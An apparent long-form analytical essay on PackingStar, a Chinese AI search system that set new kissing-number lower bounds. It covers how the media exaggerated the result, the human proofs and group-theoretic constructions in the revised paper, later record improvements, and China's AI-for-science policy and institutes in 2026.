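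Simon Wang quotes the team describing the problem as "using the fewest bits to compress the most information". This is closer to data compression than to error-correcting codes, which add digits so that a message can survive noise. The strongest claim about uses, that the solutions "unlock advances" in data storage, quantum coding and high-speed telecommunications, is in an aggregator's summary of an English news report, *Chinese scientists push limits of 300-year-old math problem in sphere packing*. The preprint contains no advances in these areas.

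### A 300-year-old problem "solved"

The headline of that English report refers only to pushing limits, but its text says the researchers used AI "to solve a 300-year-old maths problem". The aggregator adds that PackingStar computed optimal packings beyond dimension 24. Both statements are wrong. The 300-year-old problem, which Newton and Gregory supposedly discussed, was about three dimensions, and Schütte and van der Waerden solved it in 1953. The exact kissing numbers in dimensions 25 to 31 are still unknown, and Ma and colleagues list the lack of optimality proofs as a limitation of their system. The summary also gives the kissing number in dimension 24 as 196,950, which is 390 more than the proven maximum.

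The preprint contains some hopeful guesses about optimality. Ma and colleagues suggest that their arrangement in dimension 25 might be the largest possible, but Takhanov and Yun added two spheres to it seven months later. Ma and colleagues also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" that their way of combining sets of Leech vectors is the best within this construction, but in dimension 27 the division into four triangles does better. A third guess, that 578 is very likely the maximum for K(17, 1/3), is based on each of the arrangement's two layers being optimal in 16 dimensions. That makes 578 a natural candidate, but a larger arrangement need not consist of two such layers.

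Chinese coverage exaggerated the result too. Wang Chun's headline uses 攻克, a verb for capturing a fortress or conquering a difficulty, although the article describes new records, not a solution. Popular Science had used "solving" for Ganzhinov's three lower bounds the previous October. Chinese reporting soon treated the problem as open again. Zhao Guangli's *浙江大学联合阿里云发起国内首个AI自主科研挑战* (2026) describes a challenge that Zhejiang University and Alibaba Cloud launched on 22 September, in which an AI system called Qiushi Engine was to study the kissing number problem for 72 hours without a break to test whether AI could complete an entire research process.

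Chinese and foreign coverage had different strengths. Wang Chun says much more about the organisation and computing behind the project, including a reported saving of over 100,000 GPU hours, but mentions none of its mathematical limits. AcademicJobs lists the new bounds next to the old ones and states that PackingStar supplies constructions, not proofs. It also attributes the slogan "Seeds to spheres—AI unlocks limits" to Qi Yuan, without saying where he said it. Neither account quotes a mathematician from outside the project.

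Four months later, Science and Technology Daily used much the same language about an American company, OpenAI, which had found a new arrangement of points for Paul Erdős's unit distance problem. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among a given number of points in the plane, that can be exactly one unit apart. In *接连破解经典难题，AI正深度融入数学研究核心环节* (2026), Zhang Jiaxin describes AI moving from computing assistance to proofs and new constructions, and predicts in a section heading that it will become a stronger "research partner". Zhang also devotes a section to AI proofs that look convincing but are wrong, and to the reviewers who cannot keep up with them. Wang Chun had less reason to raise that concern, since a computer can check PackingStar's arrangements pair by pair.

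## The revised paper of 2026 and AI systems that write proofs

The PackingStar paper changed a good deal after the announcement. Ma and colleagues cite Henry Cohn's online table of kissing numbers as it stood on 24 May 2026, so the revised version dates from late May at the earliest. The revised version lists 15 improved bounds and more than 8,000 arrangements, over 6,000 of them in dimension 14. It also describes the method in full, including the test without the Corrector. The largest addition is mathematical work by people, who proved that some of the arrangements are the best possible under certain conditions and connected one family of them to a famous group in algebra.

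The 15 bounds are the seven in dimensions 25 to 31, seven generalized kissing numbers, and the 1,146 spheres in dimension 13. The dimension 13 bound is a record only among rational arrangements, but the other 14 each raise the best listed number for their problem.

Ma and colleagues also became more modest about how PackingStar compares with other AI systems. In February they wrote that AlphaEvolve could not scale to higher dimensions, and they called their work the first systematic breakthrough of its kind. They now call PackingStar "complementary" to systems such as AlphaEvolve, and their results "an early example" of AI-driven progress on a problem of the calibre of those David Hilbert posed in 1900. (The kissing problem was not on Hilbert's list, but his eighteenth problem covers sphere packing.) Parts of the text are still in draft, and one passage of the supplement contains a "citation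 needed" note.

### Families instead of single arrangements

Earlier work mostly looked for one arrangement with as many spheres as possible. The revised paper is about what Ma and colleagues call an extremal configuration space, the set of all arrangements of a given size that use only cosines from a given list and have no room for another vector with allowed cosines. Rotated, reflected and renumbered copies count as one arrangement.

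In the plane, with −1, −1/2, 0 and 1/2 as the allowed cosines, only the hexagon, with six vectors, and the square, with four, have no room for another vector. Each is the only member of its own space. An arrangement is therefore "extremal" if no vector can be added to it, even if another arrangement has more. Ma and colleagues use "constellation" for the set of largest possible arrangements with a given list of cosines.

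In higher dimensions these sets can have many members, and the one for 81 vectors in dimension 12 has at least 31. Some are far more symmetric than others, but in all of them each vector has cosine 1/4 with 36 others, −1/8 with 32 and −1/2 with 12. These counts follow from the proof that 81 is the maximum number of vectors for these cosines.

Mathematicians already knew that the best arrangement need not be unique. Ferenc Szöllősi's third way of placing 40 spheres in dimension 5 is one example, and Ma and colleagues cite others. Ma and colleagues also give the phenomenon a name and a precise definition, and add a much larger collection of examples. PackingStar's reward depends only on the size of the table, so these examples were by-products that people decided were worth studying.

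Ma and colleagues conclude from the collection that only a few very symmetric arrangements lead to new records in other dimensions. The most symmetric set of 81 led to 405 and 567, and a symmetric set of 488 Leech vectors led to 496. Establishing a general rule would require running as many searches from the less symmetric members and finding that they fail.

### From 27 spheres to 142,155

The records in dimensions 12, 20 and 21 fit together inside the arrangement of 891 vectors in dimension 22, which mathematicians already knew. It contains 693 copies of the equally well-known set of 27 vectors in six dimensions. Each of the 891 vectors belongs to 21 copies, since 693 × 27 = 891 × 21, and two copies share either three vectors or none. Suitable copies combine as follows:

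| Dimension | Vectors | How the copies of 27 combine |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 27 | One copy |
| 12 | 81 | Three copies with no vector in common |
| 18 | 243 | Nine copies with no vector in common |
| 20 | 405 | Two sets of 243 that share 81 vectors |
| 21 | 567 | The 405 and a group of 162 more |
| 22 | 891 | The 405 and three groups of 162 |

The way these copies meet is typical of the groups that the German mathematician Bernd Fischer studied around 1970. A group here is a complete set of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. They belong to infinite families, except for 26 "sporadic" groups, including Fischer's group Fi22, which has about 65 trillion elements. The symmetries of the 891 vectors come from a smaller related group, sometimes written Fi21.

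Since the 891 vectors are made of overlapping sets of 27, Ma and colleagues asked whether there is a larger arrangement, with Fi22 as its group, made in the same way from overlapping sets of 891.

They could predict its size before constructing it. Fi22 acts on a known network of 3,510 points, each linked to 693 others, and the 891 also contains 693 copies of the 27. Suppose that each point stands for a set of 891 vectors, and that linked sets share 27 of them. The 693 overlaps within one set are then its 693 copies of the 27. Each vector lies in 21 of those overlaps, so it belongs to 22 sets in all. The total number of vectors must be 3,510 × 891 / 22 = 142,155.

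The *ATLAS of Finite Groups*, a 1985 reference work, lists Fi22 as able to permute exactly 142,155 objects and to act by rotations and reflections in 78 dimensions. Ma and colleagues chose a vector in that space that the right subgroup leaves fixed, applied the whole group to it and obtained 142,155 different vectors. The cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/2, −5/16, −1/8, 1/16 or 1/4. Ganzhinov used the same general method to set his 2022 records.

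PackingStar found the sets of 81, 405 and 567, which drew attention to the pattern. People recognised these sets as slices of the 891, made the connection with Fischer's groups, predicted the number 142,155 and built the arrangement from published tables, without any search in 78 dimensions. Ma and colleagues list this result as the product of human analysis of PackingStar's data.

They call it the first explicit realization of Fi22 as a set of points on a sphere. The group and its action in 78 dimensions were already known, so the new part is the set of points and its geometry. It is not a record in the usual sense, because the list gives no earlier figure to compare it with. Ma and colleagues also found gaps where more vectors fit, so K(78, 1/4) is larger than 142,155.

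### Proofs for a fixed list of cosines

The revised paper also contains proofs of optimality, which people produced with established methods and ordinary software. The proofs cover the arrangements of 81 vectors in dimension 12, 405 in dimension 20, 567 in dimension 21 and 352 in dimension 22. Each proof shows that no larger arrangement uses only the same cosines.

The 352 vectors, for example, have pairwise cosines of −1, −1/5 and 1/5, so the lines through any two vectors that are not opposite each other meet at the same angle, about 78.5 degrees. Each line holds at most two of the vectors, one in each direction, so it is enough to count lines. Choosing one vector from each of N lines gives an N × N Gram matrix.

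1. The squares of its entries add up to N + N(N − 1)/25, because the diagonal has N ones and every other entry is 1/5 or −1/5.
2. In 22 dimensions, the matrix has at most 22 nonzero eigenvalues, numbers that measure how far the vectors spread out in each of 22 perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to N, and their squares add up to the same total as the squares of the entries. That total is smallest when all 22 eigenvalues are equal to N/22, so it is at least N²/22.
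3. Therefore N²/22 ≤ N + N(N − 1)/25. Dividing by N and multiplying by 550 gives 25N ≤ 550 + 22(N − 1), or 3N ≤ 528. So N is at most 176.

With n dimensions and cosines of ±α, the same steps give the classical bound n(1 − α²)/(1 − nα²), if nα² is less than 1. Here the maximum is 176 lines, or 352 vectors, exactly the size of the arrangement.

Both the bound and the arrangement were already known. Lines are called equiangular if every pair meets at the same angle, and mathematicians have known a set of 176 such lines in 22 dimensions since the 1970s. Any 352 vectors with these three cosines must be the two directions of 176 equiangular lines. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement had already been found as a set of lines, and they connect it with another sporadic group, the Higman–Sims group. They also suspect that only one such arrangement exists, which would make theirs the same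 as the known one.

They claim to be the first to recognise it as a record for K(22, 1/5). The best listed value was 338, from a book published in 2001. It seems that people who study equiangular lines and people who compile tables of spherical codes had not checked each other's results. Raising the value from 338 to 352 is a useful correction to a table, but it does not add a new object to geometry.

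The February preprint attributed the 352 vectors to people who had studied PackingStar's structures. The revised paper's list includes them among PackingStar's own discoveries, without the mark for human analysis.

For the 81, 405 and 567 vectors, the allowed cosines are −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4. The proof uses the polynomial

p(t) = (t − 1/4)(t + 1/8)(t + 1/2),

which is zero at each of them. Take N vectors in n dimensions, with n less than 24, and work out p for the cosine of every ordered pair, including each vector with itself. However the vectors are placed, the average of these N² values is at least (24 − n)/(64n). If only the three cosines occur, every pair of different vectors contributes zero, and each vector paired with itself contributes p(1) = 81/64. The average is then 81/(64N), and it follows that N is at most 81n/(24 − n). This gives 81 in dimension 12, 405 in dimension 20, 567 in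 dimension 21 and 891 in dimension 22, so one short formula covers the whole chain.

The argument fails if other cosines are possible. At −0.3, for example, p is about 0.019, so pairs with that cosine would raise the average and the limit on N would no longer follow. K(12, 1/4) allows every cosine up to 1/4, including −0.3. The proof therefore leaves open whether 82 vectors could fit in 12 dimensions if their cosines were not limited to the values it assumes.

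Two cases in the revised paper show that this matters. The formula gives 135 vectors in dimension 15 and 243 in dimension 18. Arrangements of both sizes exist, but Ma and colleagues mark both as smaller than the best possible when all cosines up to 1/4 are allowed. A supplementary table marks the 81 vectors the same way, which is hard to reconcile with the main list, where 81 is the best known value.

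The theorem about the 142,155 vectors requires a condition on neighbours as well as a fixed list of cosines. Each of these vectors has cosine −1/2 with exactly 154 others. Ma and colleagues prove that no larger set in 78 dimensions can use the same five cosines if every vector has at least 154 such neighbours. They use another polynomial, which is zero at four of the cosines, 404,109 at 1 and −1,701 at −1/2. The bound is 404,109 − 154 × 1,701 = 142,155. They ask whether the condition on neighbours, together with the limit of 1/4, determines the arrangement. If so, these two conditions on angles would also describe a group of 65 trillion elements.

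### What people have built from the results

Mathematicians have used PackingStar's findings to build a set of 867 vectors in dimension 18 with pairwise cosines of at most 5/14, larger than any such set known before. The revised paper's introduction mentions this result in one sentence and does not name the mathematicians. A cosine of 5/14 corresponds to an angle of about 69.1 degrees, slightly less than the 70.5 degrees required of spheres that all touch the same two others. PackingStar's record for that stricter limit in dimension 18 is 704. The 867 vectors are good evidence that others could reuse PackingStar's findings, but they are only one example, while the abstract refers to "subsequent breakthroughs".

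Ma and colleagues' follow-up produced more records than PackingStar did. After noticing that their best arrangements were slices of a larger one, they looked for other good slices of the 891 vectors and of arrangements inside the Leech lattice. Their method, which they call the genealogy method, uses a genetic algorithm, an older kind of search that repeatedly varies and recombines its best candidates. Filling the gaps in some slices gave 25 new lower bounds in dimensions 13 to 22. For example, the lower bound in dimension 20 with cosines of at most 3/10 rose from 641 to 840.

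These 25 bounds are for unusual angles that have been studied less than the kissing problem, so they were probably easier to improve. Even so, they came from an idea people had after reading PackingStar's output, and a conventional search was enough to find them.

Henry Cohn also helped with the interpretation. Ma and colleagues thank him for suggestions on the generalized arrangements and call the neat description of the 252 vectors in dimension 14 "Cohn's construction".

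The output also raised new questions. The 578 vectors in dimension 17 contain two copies of the 288-vector arrangement in 16 dimensions. In the most symmetric version, both copies fit inside the known 16-dimensional arrangement of 4,320 spheres. Since 4,320 is 15 × 288, Ma and colleagues wondered whether 15 separate copies could fill that arrangement.

They proved that the 4,320 vectors contain at most 12 separate copies of the 288. The 4,320 vectors form 135 crosses of 32 vectors each, and every copy of the 288 consists of nine crosses. There are only 960 ways to choose the nine, so a computer could use the symmetries to rule out 13 separate copies. Twelve copies always leave 27 crosses, and the relations between these crosses follow the same pattern as those between the 27 vectors in six dimensions.

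PackingStar's division of 126 vectors into 42 triangles, which accounts for most of the gain in dimension 31, still has no explanation. Ma and colleagues show that the vectors cannot be cut into 21 flat hexagons, which would have given the obvious explanation, since each hexagon splits into two triangles. The 126 vectors lie on 63 lines, and each hexagon contains three of them. One can mark 28 of the lines so that every hexagon contains an odd number of marked lines. If 21 hexagons used each line once, the number of marked lines would be a sum of 21 odd numbers and therefore odd, but 28 is even.

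The program thus found a division that the simplest human idea could not have produced. Ma and colleagues can verify and use this division, but they have not explained it geometrically.

### The record tables at the end of 2026

The revised paper includes a table of kissing numbers for dimensions 1 to 24 and its own results for dimensions 25 to 31. At least ten of these figures were out of date by the end of the year:

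| Dimension | In the revised paper | By the end of 2026 | Source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 593 | 604 | A group of collaborating AI agents |
| 12 | 840 | 841 | Numerical optimisation |
| 19 | 11,692 | 11,948 | Ho's better code |
| 25 | 197,056 | 197,058 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 26 | 198,550 | 198,552 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 27 | 200,044 | 200,046 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 28 | 204,520 | 204,522 | Takhanov and Yun |
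| 29 | 209,496 | 209,497 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 30 | 220,440 | 220,442 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 31 | 238,350 | 238,354 | Takhanov and Yun |

PackingStar therefore no longer holds any of its seven records for ordinary kissing numbers, but the new records were set by adding between one and four spheres to its arrangements. In dimension 27, the record is still below the 200,528 that a better division would give.

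Beyond PackingStar's range, Lin raised seven records between dimensions 32 and 39.

### An AI model that proved a bound

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science by Astra, a model it had not yet released. In the Scientific American article *OpenAI cracks the hidden math*, Murtagh describes one of them as breaking a 48-year-old barrier in high-dimensional sphere packing. This seems to refer to the general upper bound that Grigorii Kabatyanskii and Vladimir Levenshtein published in 1978 on how densely one can pack points on a sphere, or spheres in space, in high dimensions. OpenAI's results include better upper bounds for such arrangements.

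PackingStar produces only lower bounds, which a computer can check even if no one understands the arrangement. An upper bound for high dimensions covers infinitely many cases, so only a proof can establish it, and the model had to supply that proof.

Murtagh attributes the advance to the model, though people had posed the problem and developed the theory around it over decades, and OpenAI decided which results to announce. In the PackingStar project, people did much more of the work, from setting up the searches to explaining the arrangements and writing the proofs.

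Ma and colleagues conclude the revised paper by recommending "a productive division of labour" in which AI reveals the geometry hidden in large search spaces and proof turns the patterns into knowledge. This describes their own project fairly, but it is less convincing as a general account of what AI can contribute, since within months a general-purpose model had produced the proof for a closely related problem. Language models have also helped search for arrangements. AI agents raised the record in dimension 11, and Lin's coding assistant proposed the search loop used to set several other records.

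The word "partner" therefore covers at least two roles. In the weaker sense, a research partner finds new examples that people then explain, as PackingStar did with the 81 vectors in dimension 12. In the stronger sense, it also supplies the explanation, which AI could do by August 2026.

However, a more capable system is not necessarily more of a partner. Partnership suggests an exchange, as in the PackingStar project. The program found the 81 vectors, people recognised the larger pattern behind them, and that pattern led to 25 further bounds and the arrangement in 78 dimensions. A model that is given a famous problem and returns a finished proof may require far less human input. People can learn from the proof afterwards, but during the work the model is closer to an independent researcher than to a collaborator.

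## The institute's place in China's AI-for-science programme in 2026

The institute's talk of a new research paradigm closely follows national policy that predates the institute. Xinhua's *China launches project to promote use of AI in sci-tech research* (2023) reported in late March that the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Natural Science Foundation had begun a national project called Artificial Intelligence for Science. Li (2023), in *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled*, lists its basic sciences as mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy, and its applied fields as drug discovery, gene research, breeding and new materials. The ministry promised more public computing power for AI and encouraged research bodies to open their data. Li added that experts expected AI for science to help revolutionise the research paradigm.

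In the same week, the foundation invited grant applications for explainable and generalizable AI. NSFC's *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023) again listed mathematics among the priorities, along with medicine, biology, physics and materials. An AI system for a problem in pure geometry therefore fitted national priorities from the start.

In August 2025 the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, a plan to spread AI through the economy and society by 2035. Science and technology is the first of the plan's six fields. The council told ministries and provinces to explore AI-driven ways of doing research, speed up major discoveries "from zero to one", develop large scientific models and build shared data sets. It set adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by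 2030, but no numerical target for science. This leaves institutes considerable freedom to choose what they present as success.

China's national legislature passed the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights the plan's promise of "extraordinary measures" for AI and other frontier technologies. The plan's wording on AI in research largely repeats the State Council's. It lists quantum technology, life sciences, new materials, new energy and 6G as fields to combine with AI, but not mathematics.

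Under the plan, the government also intends both to encourage and to regulate "new R&D institutes", a category that includes the institute. It wants to judge basic research by originality and academic value, with international peer review, and applied research mainly by how users and the market respond.

### Shanghai's calls and funds

Shanghai has turned the national policy into calls for projects. In 2025 the city's economy and informatization commission opened a scheme whose name means "a hundred teams, a hundred projects". Each team must include AI scientists, specialists in the field and engineers, and must share its data, models and tools on the city's open AI-for-science platform. The commission's slogan in the call is that industry sets the questions, scientists answer them and AI solves them. Wang Chun, who reported on PackingStar for Science and Technology Daily, uses almost the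 same slogan to describe the institute's platform, NovaInspire, so the commission may have had that platform in mind.

A year later Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) added "mathematics and quantum" to the fields it supports. PackingStar was probably not the reason, because mathematics had been on the national list since 2023. The money is for young scientists, from China or abroad, who work on scientific questions that matter to industry and who might start companies, so a record for spheres in 31 dimensions would fit the criteria poorly.

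Other public money comes from investment funds. Shanghai Guotou, the city's state investment company, launched a fund for AI for science in March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *Look ahead to laying out brain-computer interface and other tracks* (2026). City News Service reports a more general venture fund for AI companies, which started with 3 billion yuan. Research grants can be much smaller. In April 2025 the city's science commission and the Shanghai AI Laboratory invited proposals on large AI models, including their reasoning on scientific tasks. Some of the grants were worth 500,000 yuan for the first phase. The laboratory, the institute's larger neighbour, therefore helps decide which research the city funds.

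Beijing has a competing programme. In its draft action plan for 2025 to 2027, *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划（2025-2027年）*, the city proposes moving research from small "workshops" to shared platforms that serve at least 100 organisations by 2027, and wants at least eight showcase applications. Shanghai also sought original "demonstration results" in its 2025 call. Institutes in both cities therefore have good reason to look for results that are easy to announce.

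### Dasheng and the upgraded NovaInspire

On 1 March 2026, two weeks after the PackingStar announcement, the institute launched an AI agent called Dasheng and an upgraded NovaInspire. A researcher gives Dasheng an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent breaks the project into tasks, chooses tools and carries out the tasks. It can run several copies of itself for long jobs. The institute intends Dasheng for life sciences, earth sciences and the humanities, among other fields.

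Dasheng is supposed to do much of the research itself, whereas the service Cheng Yuan described in 2025 left the work to other researchers. This is closer to the idea of AI in every stage of research, although a person still chooses the question. Jiang calls Dasheng a "super scientific research partner" in the People's Daily. The word "partner" did not appear in the accounts of PackingStar published weeks earlier, in February.

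Dasheng gets its tools from the NovaInspire platform. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, the platform holds over 400 scientific models and tools, 22 petabytes of data, and 500 million papers and patent records. These figures are little evidence of how much anyone uses it. The best evidence of use is that the institute works with 43 research teams at Fudan University and supports 18 interdisciplinary centres. But Fudan helped found the institute and build the platform, so these teams are not customers who chose it over a rival. Neither the city government nor Jiang gives a number of users or describes a finding that Dasheng has made.

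Jiang's examples of scientific work come from the institute's specialised models. The Suiren materials model has a library of 12,000 candidate molecules, which researchers use to train programs that propose new electrolytes for lithium batteries. The Nvwa RNA model helps design drugs made of siRNA, short pieces of RNA that can switch off a chosen gene. Jiang says it has overcome key bottlenecks but does not specify them, and he names no finished drug or battery. The climate model PI@Climate has a stronger record because it already supports research, policy-making and international negotiations. The institute has also helped start two companies, Gewu Zhiyan and Fuxi Zhisuan.

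PackingStar appears in neither account. The omission is odd if the result was the historic breakthrough described in the February reports, and it suggests that the institute's public standing depends more on its work in weather, materials and drugs.

### From spheres to drugs

NovaInspire took over methods from PackingStar for materials and drug research. They include what Wang Chun calls "operators", short routines for basic calculations on a graphics processor (GPU). The team had written its own operators, reorganised the flow of calculations and added automatic checkpoints, which save a program's state so that a job running on a thousand GPUs can continue after a fault instead of starting again. Wang Chun says that the search became several times faster and that the project saved more than 100,000 GPU hours, which is a little over four days on a thousand GPUs.

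Engineering of this kind could easily be useful elsewhere. Any long calculation needs checkpoints, and many need fast routines for multiplying tables of numbers.

The mathematical method is much harder to transfer. "High-dimensional" means something different in drug design, where the dimensions are all the features of a molecule that a chemist can change. PackingStar also depends on a test that is exact and takes very little computation: it counts the rows of a table and checks by arithmetic whether each row is allowed. Nobody can calculate with the same certainty whether a molecule will work in a patient or an electrolyte will last in a battery. Simulations can estimate these outcomes, but somebody eventually has to make the substance and test it.

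Part of the method might still carry over. Suppose chemists want to test as many of Suiren's 12,000 molecules as possible, with no two too similar. This problem has the same form as PackingStar's search for sets of Leech vectors, so removing some choices and refilling the gaps could help here too. That would be a sensible use, though more modest than discovering drugs, and no published result shows that anyone has tried it.

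In *人工智能驱动的科研新范式及学科应用研究*, the Chinese science-policy researchers Yu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) examine the conditions under which AI-driven research suits each discipline. They accept that a new paradigm exists, but their approach implies that its success in one field is weak evidence that it will succeed in another.

### The World AI Conference in July

In July 2026 Shanghai's World AI Conference held a forum on "AI-native closed-loop discovery". In a closed loop, AI proposes something, an experiment or calculation tests it, and the result guides the next proposal. Fudan and the institute had recommended such loops in their 2025 white paper.

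Peng Huisheng, a chemist at Fudan, told the forum that AI for science "cannot remain merely a tool" and must become an ecosystem of people, machines, data and experiments. Other speakers were more reserved. Wang Jian, founder of Alibaba Cloud, wanted technology to strengthen human abilities instead of just replacing them. Nobel laureate Arieh Warshel, who uses AI in enzyme design, warned that AI works only when combined with deep knowledge of physics and chemistry.

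China Daily's *WAIC holds AI for science forum* (2026) does not mention the institute among the speakers or organisers. The institute's visible contribution was to the Fuxi weather constellation, a satellite project that the forum presented as Fudan's. Han (2026), in *上海“星枢计划”首发星座在WAIC正式发布*, names the institute, Fudan and the company 巡天千河 as joint developers of the Fuxi satellite, one of the first three satellites in a city project for computing in space. One of the three carries most of the computing power, another takes images of the ground, and laser links connect them all so that they can analyse data in orbit without first sending all of it to Earth.

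Weather forecasting suits a closed loop better than most sciences do. Researchers can check a forecast against the actual weather within days and use the new observations to improve the model. The loop for the kissing number problem is even faster, but it runs entirely inside a computer.

The institute also used the conference to open a general scientific model, 神珍, to outside researchers. According to 机器之心's *打破模态壁垒，11B通用底座，上智院开放多模态科学基础模型「神珍」* (2026), the model has 11 billion parameters, the numbers set by training. The business news service Yicai reports that it handles six kinds of scientific information, including proteins and weather. Earlier work used a separate model for each subject, while 神珍 uses a common base for all of them, so it addresses generality more directly than PackingStar does.

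On the day of the forum, a larger alliance formed at the same conference without the institute. *WAIC 2026｜商汤大装置联合五家科研机构 启动科学发现平台战略合作* (Jiao, 2026) describes an agreement between the AI company SenseTime and five research organisations to build a platform for scientific discovery on SenseTime's computers. The five include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and institutes in Beijing and Shenzhen. Their plan covers computing power, models, tools and training, largely the same areas as NovaInspire.

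### The other main institutes

The institute is one of several public bodies in China with similar aims. The table compares it with three others.

| Body | Owner or leadership | Main task | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute | Founded by the city of Shanghai and Fudan University | Scientific models and the NovaInspire platform | Fuxi weather forecasts, PackingStar, 神珍 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Public laboratory in Shanghai; Zhou Bowen is director | Large models with both general and scientific abilities | Intern-S1-Pro; proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture with Intern-S2 |
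| Chinese Academy of Sciences | The national academy | The ScienceOne model and a research platform | Use in mechanics, astronomy and chemistry |
| AI for Science Institute, Beijing | Research institute in Beijing; E Weinan chairs its academic committee | Shared infrastructure for research | A first version of the infrastructure; automated laboratories still in development |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory works with much larger models, such as Intern-S1-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, about ninety times as many as 神珍. The gap in running costs is smaller than the gap in size, because Intern-S1-Pro uses only eight of its 512 specialised parts at a time, or 22 billion parameters, as *Towards AI4S 2.0* explains.

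The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne in July 2025 and a second version a year later. Xinhua's *China Launches Upgraded ScienceOne Omni Scientific Foundation Model* (2026) reports that the model's developers prepared eight million examples of scientific reasoning from more than 200 tasks. They also simulate molecules on supercomputers and train the model on the results, which gives it data that is in no published paper.

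*AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025), a note in the journal 科技导报, credited ScienceOne with 90 petabytes of scientific data, already four times NovaInspire's figure for 2026, though with fewer papers and tools. The note presented ScienceOne as a sign that AI was moving from helping with literature searches to acting as a "Co-Scientist". The idea of AI as a colleague was therefore common in Chinese science before PackingStar appeared.

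The Beijing institute has focused on shared facilities. E Weinan, a mathematician and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told a congress in August 2026 that AI for science had entered its "second half". In the first half, researchers built AI tools that made existing work faster. Now they have to redesign how research is organised, including how institutions judge and fund it. E expects scientists with a clear question to be able to carry out a whole project on shared platforms, without a large laboratory of their own.

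This is close to the institute's plan for NovaInspire, but E added some warnings, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research* (2026). He noted that AI specialists lead many current projects, whereas valuable questions should come from researchers in the basic sciences. He also thinks that adding scientific skills to general-purpose models piece by piece will never solve the hard problems of basic science, which need models with a different architecture.

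This last prediction already looks doubtful for mathematics. OpenAI's Astra, whose advance in high-dimensional sphere packing came out the same month, is a general-purpose model. E's advice on who should choose the questions has held up better, as the most important Chinese result of the autumn shows.

### The Ghys conjecture

On 15 October 2026 the Shanghai AI Laboratory announced a proof of the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, which the French mathematician Étienne Ghys proposed in 1995. The conjecture is about whether the chaotic behaviour of a dynamical system, a rule that repeatedly moves every point of a space, determines the system's geometric type.

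Xu Disheng, a professor at Great Bay University, had long wanted to prove the conjecture. In 2025 he noticed how useful AI models were becoming in mathematics and visited the laboratory, and a joint team began work on training a model at the start of 2026. In August the new model, Intern-S2, began trying several approaches to the conjecture and produced thousands of pages of derivations. Xu and his colleagues read them and told the model which approaches were wrong so that it could try again. After many rounds they had a proof, which a team led by Dong Bin of Peking University and the academician Liu Ruochuan checked.

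Yicai Global's *Chinese Scientists Use Shanghai AI Lab's Scientific Model to Solve First World-Class* (2026) describes the work on the Ghys conjecture as the first time a Chinese AI model had solved a world-class mathematical problem. If that is right, PackingStar had not solved one in February, despite Wang Chun's headline about a Chinese team conquering a classic problem. The simpler explanation is that PackingStar raised lower bounds but left every kissing number it worked on undetermined. The two claims could also be reconciled by arguing that PackingStar is a specialised search program and does not count as an "AI model". The narrower February claim, of a first systematic breakthrough by AI in high-dimensional geometry, is unaffected because the Ghys conjecture belongs to another field.

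The October announcement also weakens the claim that PackingStar had confirmed a new kind of collaboration, because it meant that two institutes in the same city had announced, eight months apart, that they had confirmed much the same new way of working. Wang Chun summarised the PackingStar team's method as people setting the boundaries of the research, AI building and searching at high speed, and people checking the results and drawing general conclusions from them. The Shanghai AI Laboratory described its method as a cycle of systematic exploration by the machine, expert judgment, accumulated results and corrections, and said that the proof had verified a new research paradigm.

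The two cases are less alike than their descriptions suggest. PackingStar produces tables of cosines, so mathematicians can study its output and change the settings of the next search, but they cannot challenge individual steps in its reasoning. Intern-S2 wrote out mathematical arguments that Xu, who had thought about the problem for years, could correct along the way. The laboratory believes its method will work in other basic sciences with "huge search space but scarce experts". Like the plan to use PackingStar's methods for drugs, this is a forecast from a single favourable case.

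### What a public institute gains from a record

A record in geometry earns no money and has no immediate use, so it must benefit a publicly funded institute indirectly. One benefit is that outsiders can confirm the result straight away by checking the arrangement of spheres on a computer, whereas a new battery material may need years of testing before anyone knows whether it is any good. PackingStar gave the institute this quick confirmation while it was still young; in February 2026 it was not yet three years old.

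The result also suits the government's wish to judge basic research by its originality. Originality is usually a matter of opinion, but an arrangement with more spheres than any before it is new by definition. The result is also evidence that the institute, best known for weather forecasts and industrial models, can do basic science. It may help the institute compete with universities and technology companies for young researchers.

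PackingStar also gave the institute a way to stand out with a small model. An institute that cannot match a rival's trillion-parameter model can still set records by applying a small network to a well-chosen problem.

These are inferences from policy, and the actual benefit may have been small. The launch coverage in March did not use the result, and by October the Shanghai AI Laboratory had a more impressive one. But the problem gained some standing as a test of AI in China, since Zhejiang University and Alibaba Cloud chose it for their 72-hour challenge in September.

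After OpenAI announced its proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao and Deng Yu, objected that AI companies harm the mathematical community by treating mathematical problems as benchmarks. The objection would also apply to a public institute that sought records only for publicity. Ma and colleagues can partly answer it, because they went on to study their arrangements and prove theorems about them, and other mathematicians have built on the results.

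### Chinese doubts about the new paradigm

The word "paradigm" is so common in Chinese policy documents that an institute can hardly avoid it when describing its work. Wu Libo, the institute's chair, told Jiang that the institute was helping universities to validate a new paradigm for research. Some Chinese specialists use the term more carefully.

In *AI赋能科学研究的基本特征及政策与管理趋势研究*, Yang, Li and Xiao (2024) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences find that AI strengthens each of Jim Gray's four paradigms of science. It makes better use of experimental data, helps to build theories, fits the parameters of simulations and handles huge data sets. On this view, AI improves all the existing ways of doing science, and there is no need to announce a fifth paradigm. PackingStar fits this description well because it is an improved version of earlier computer searches.

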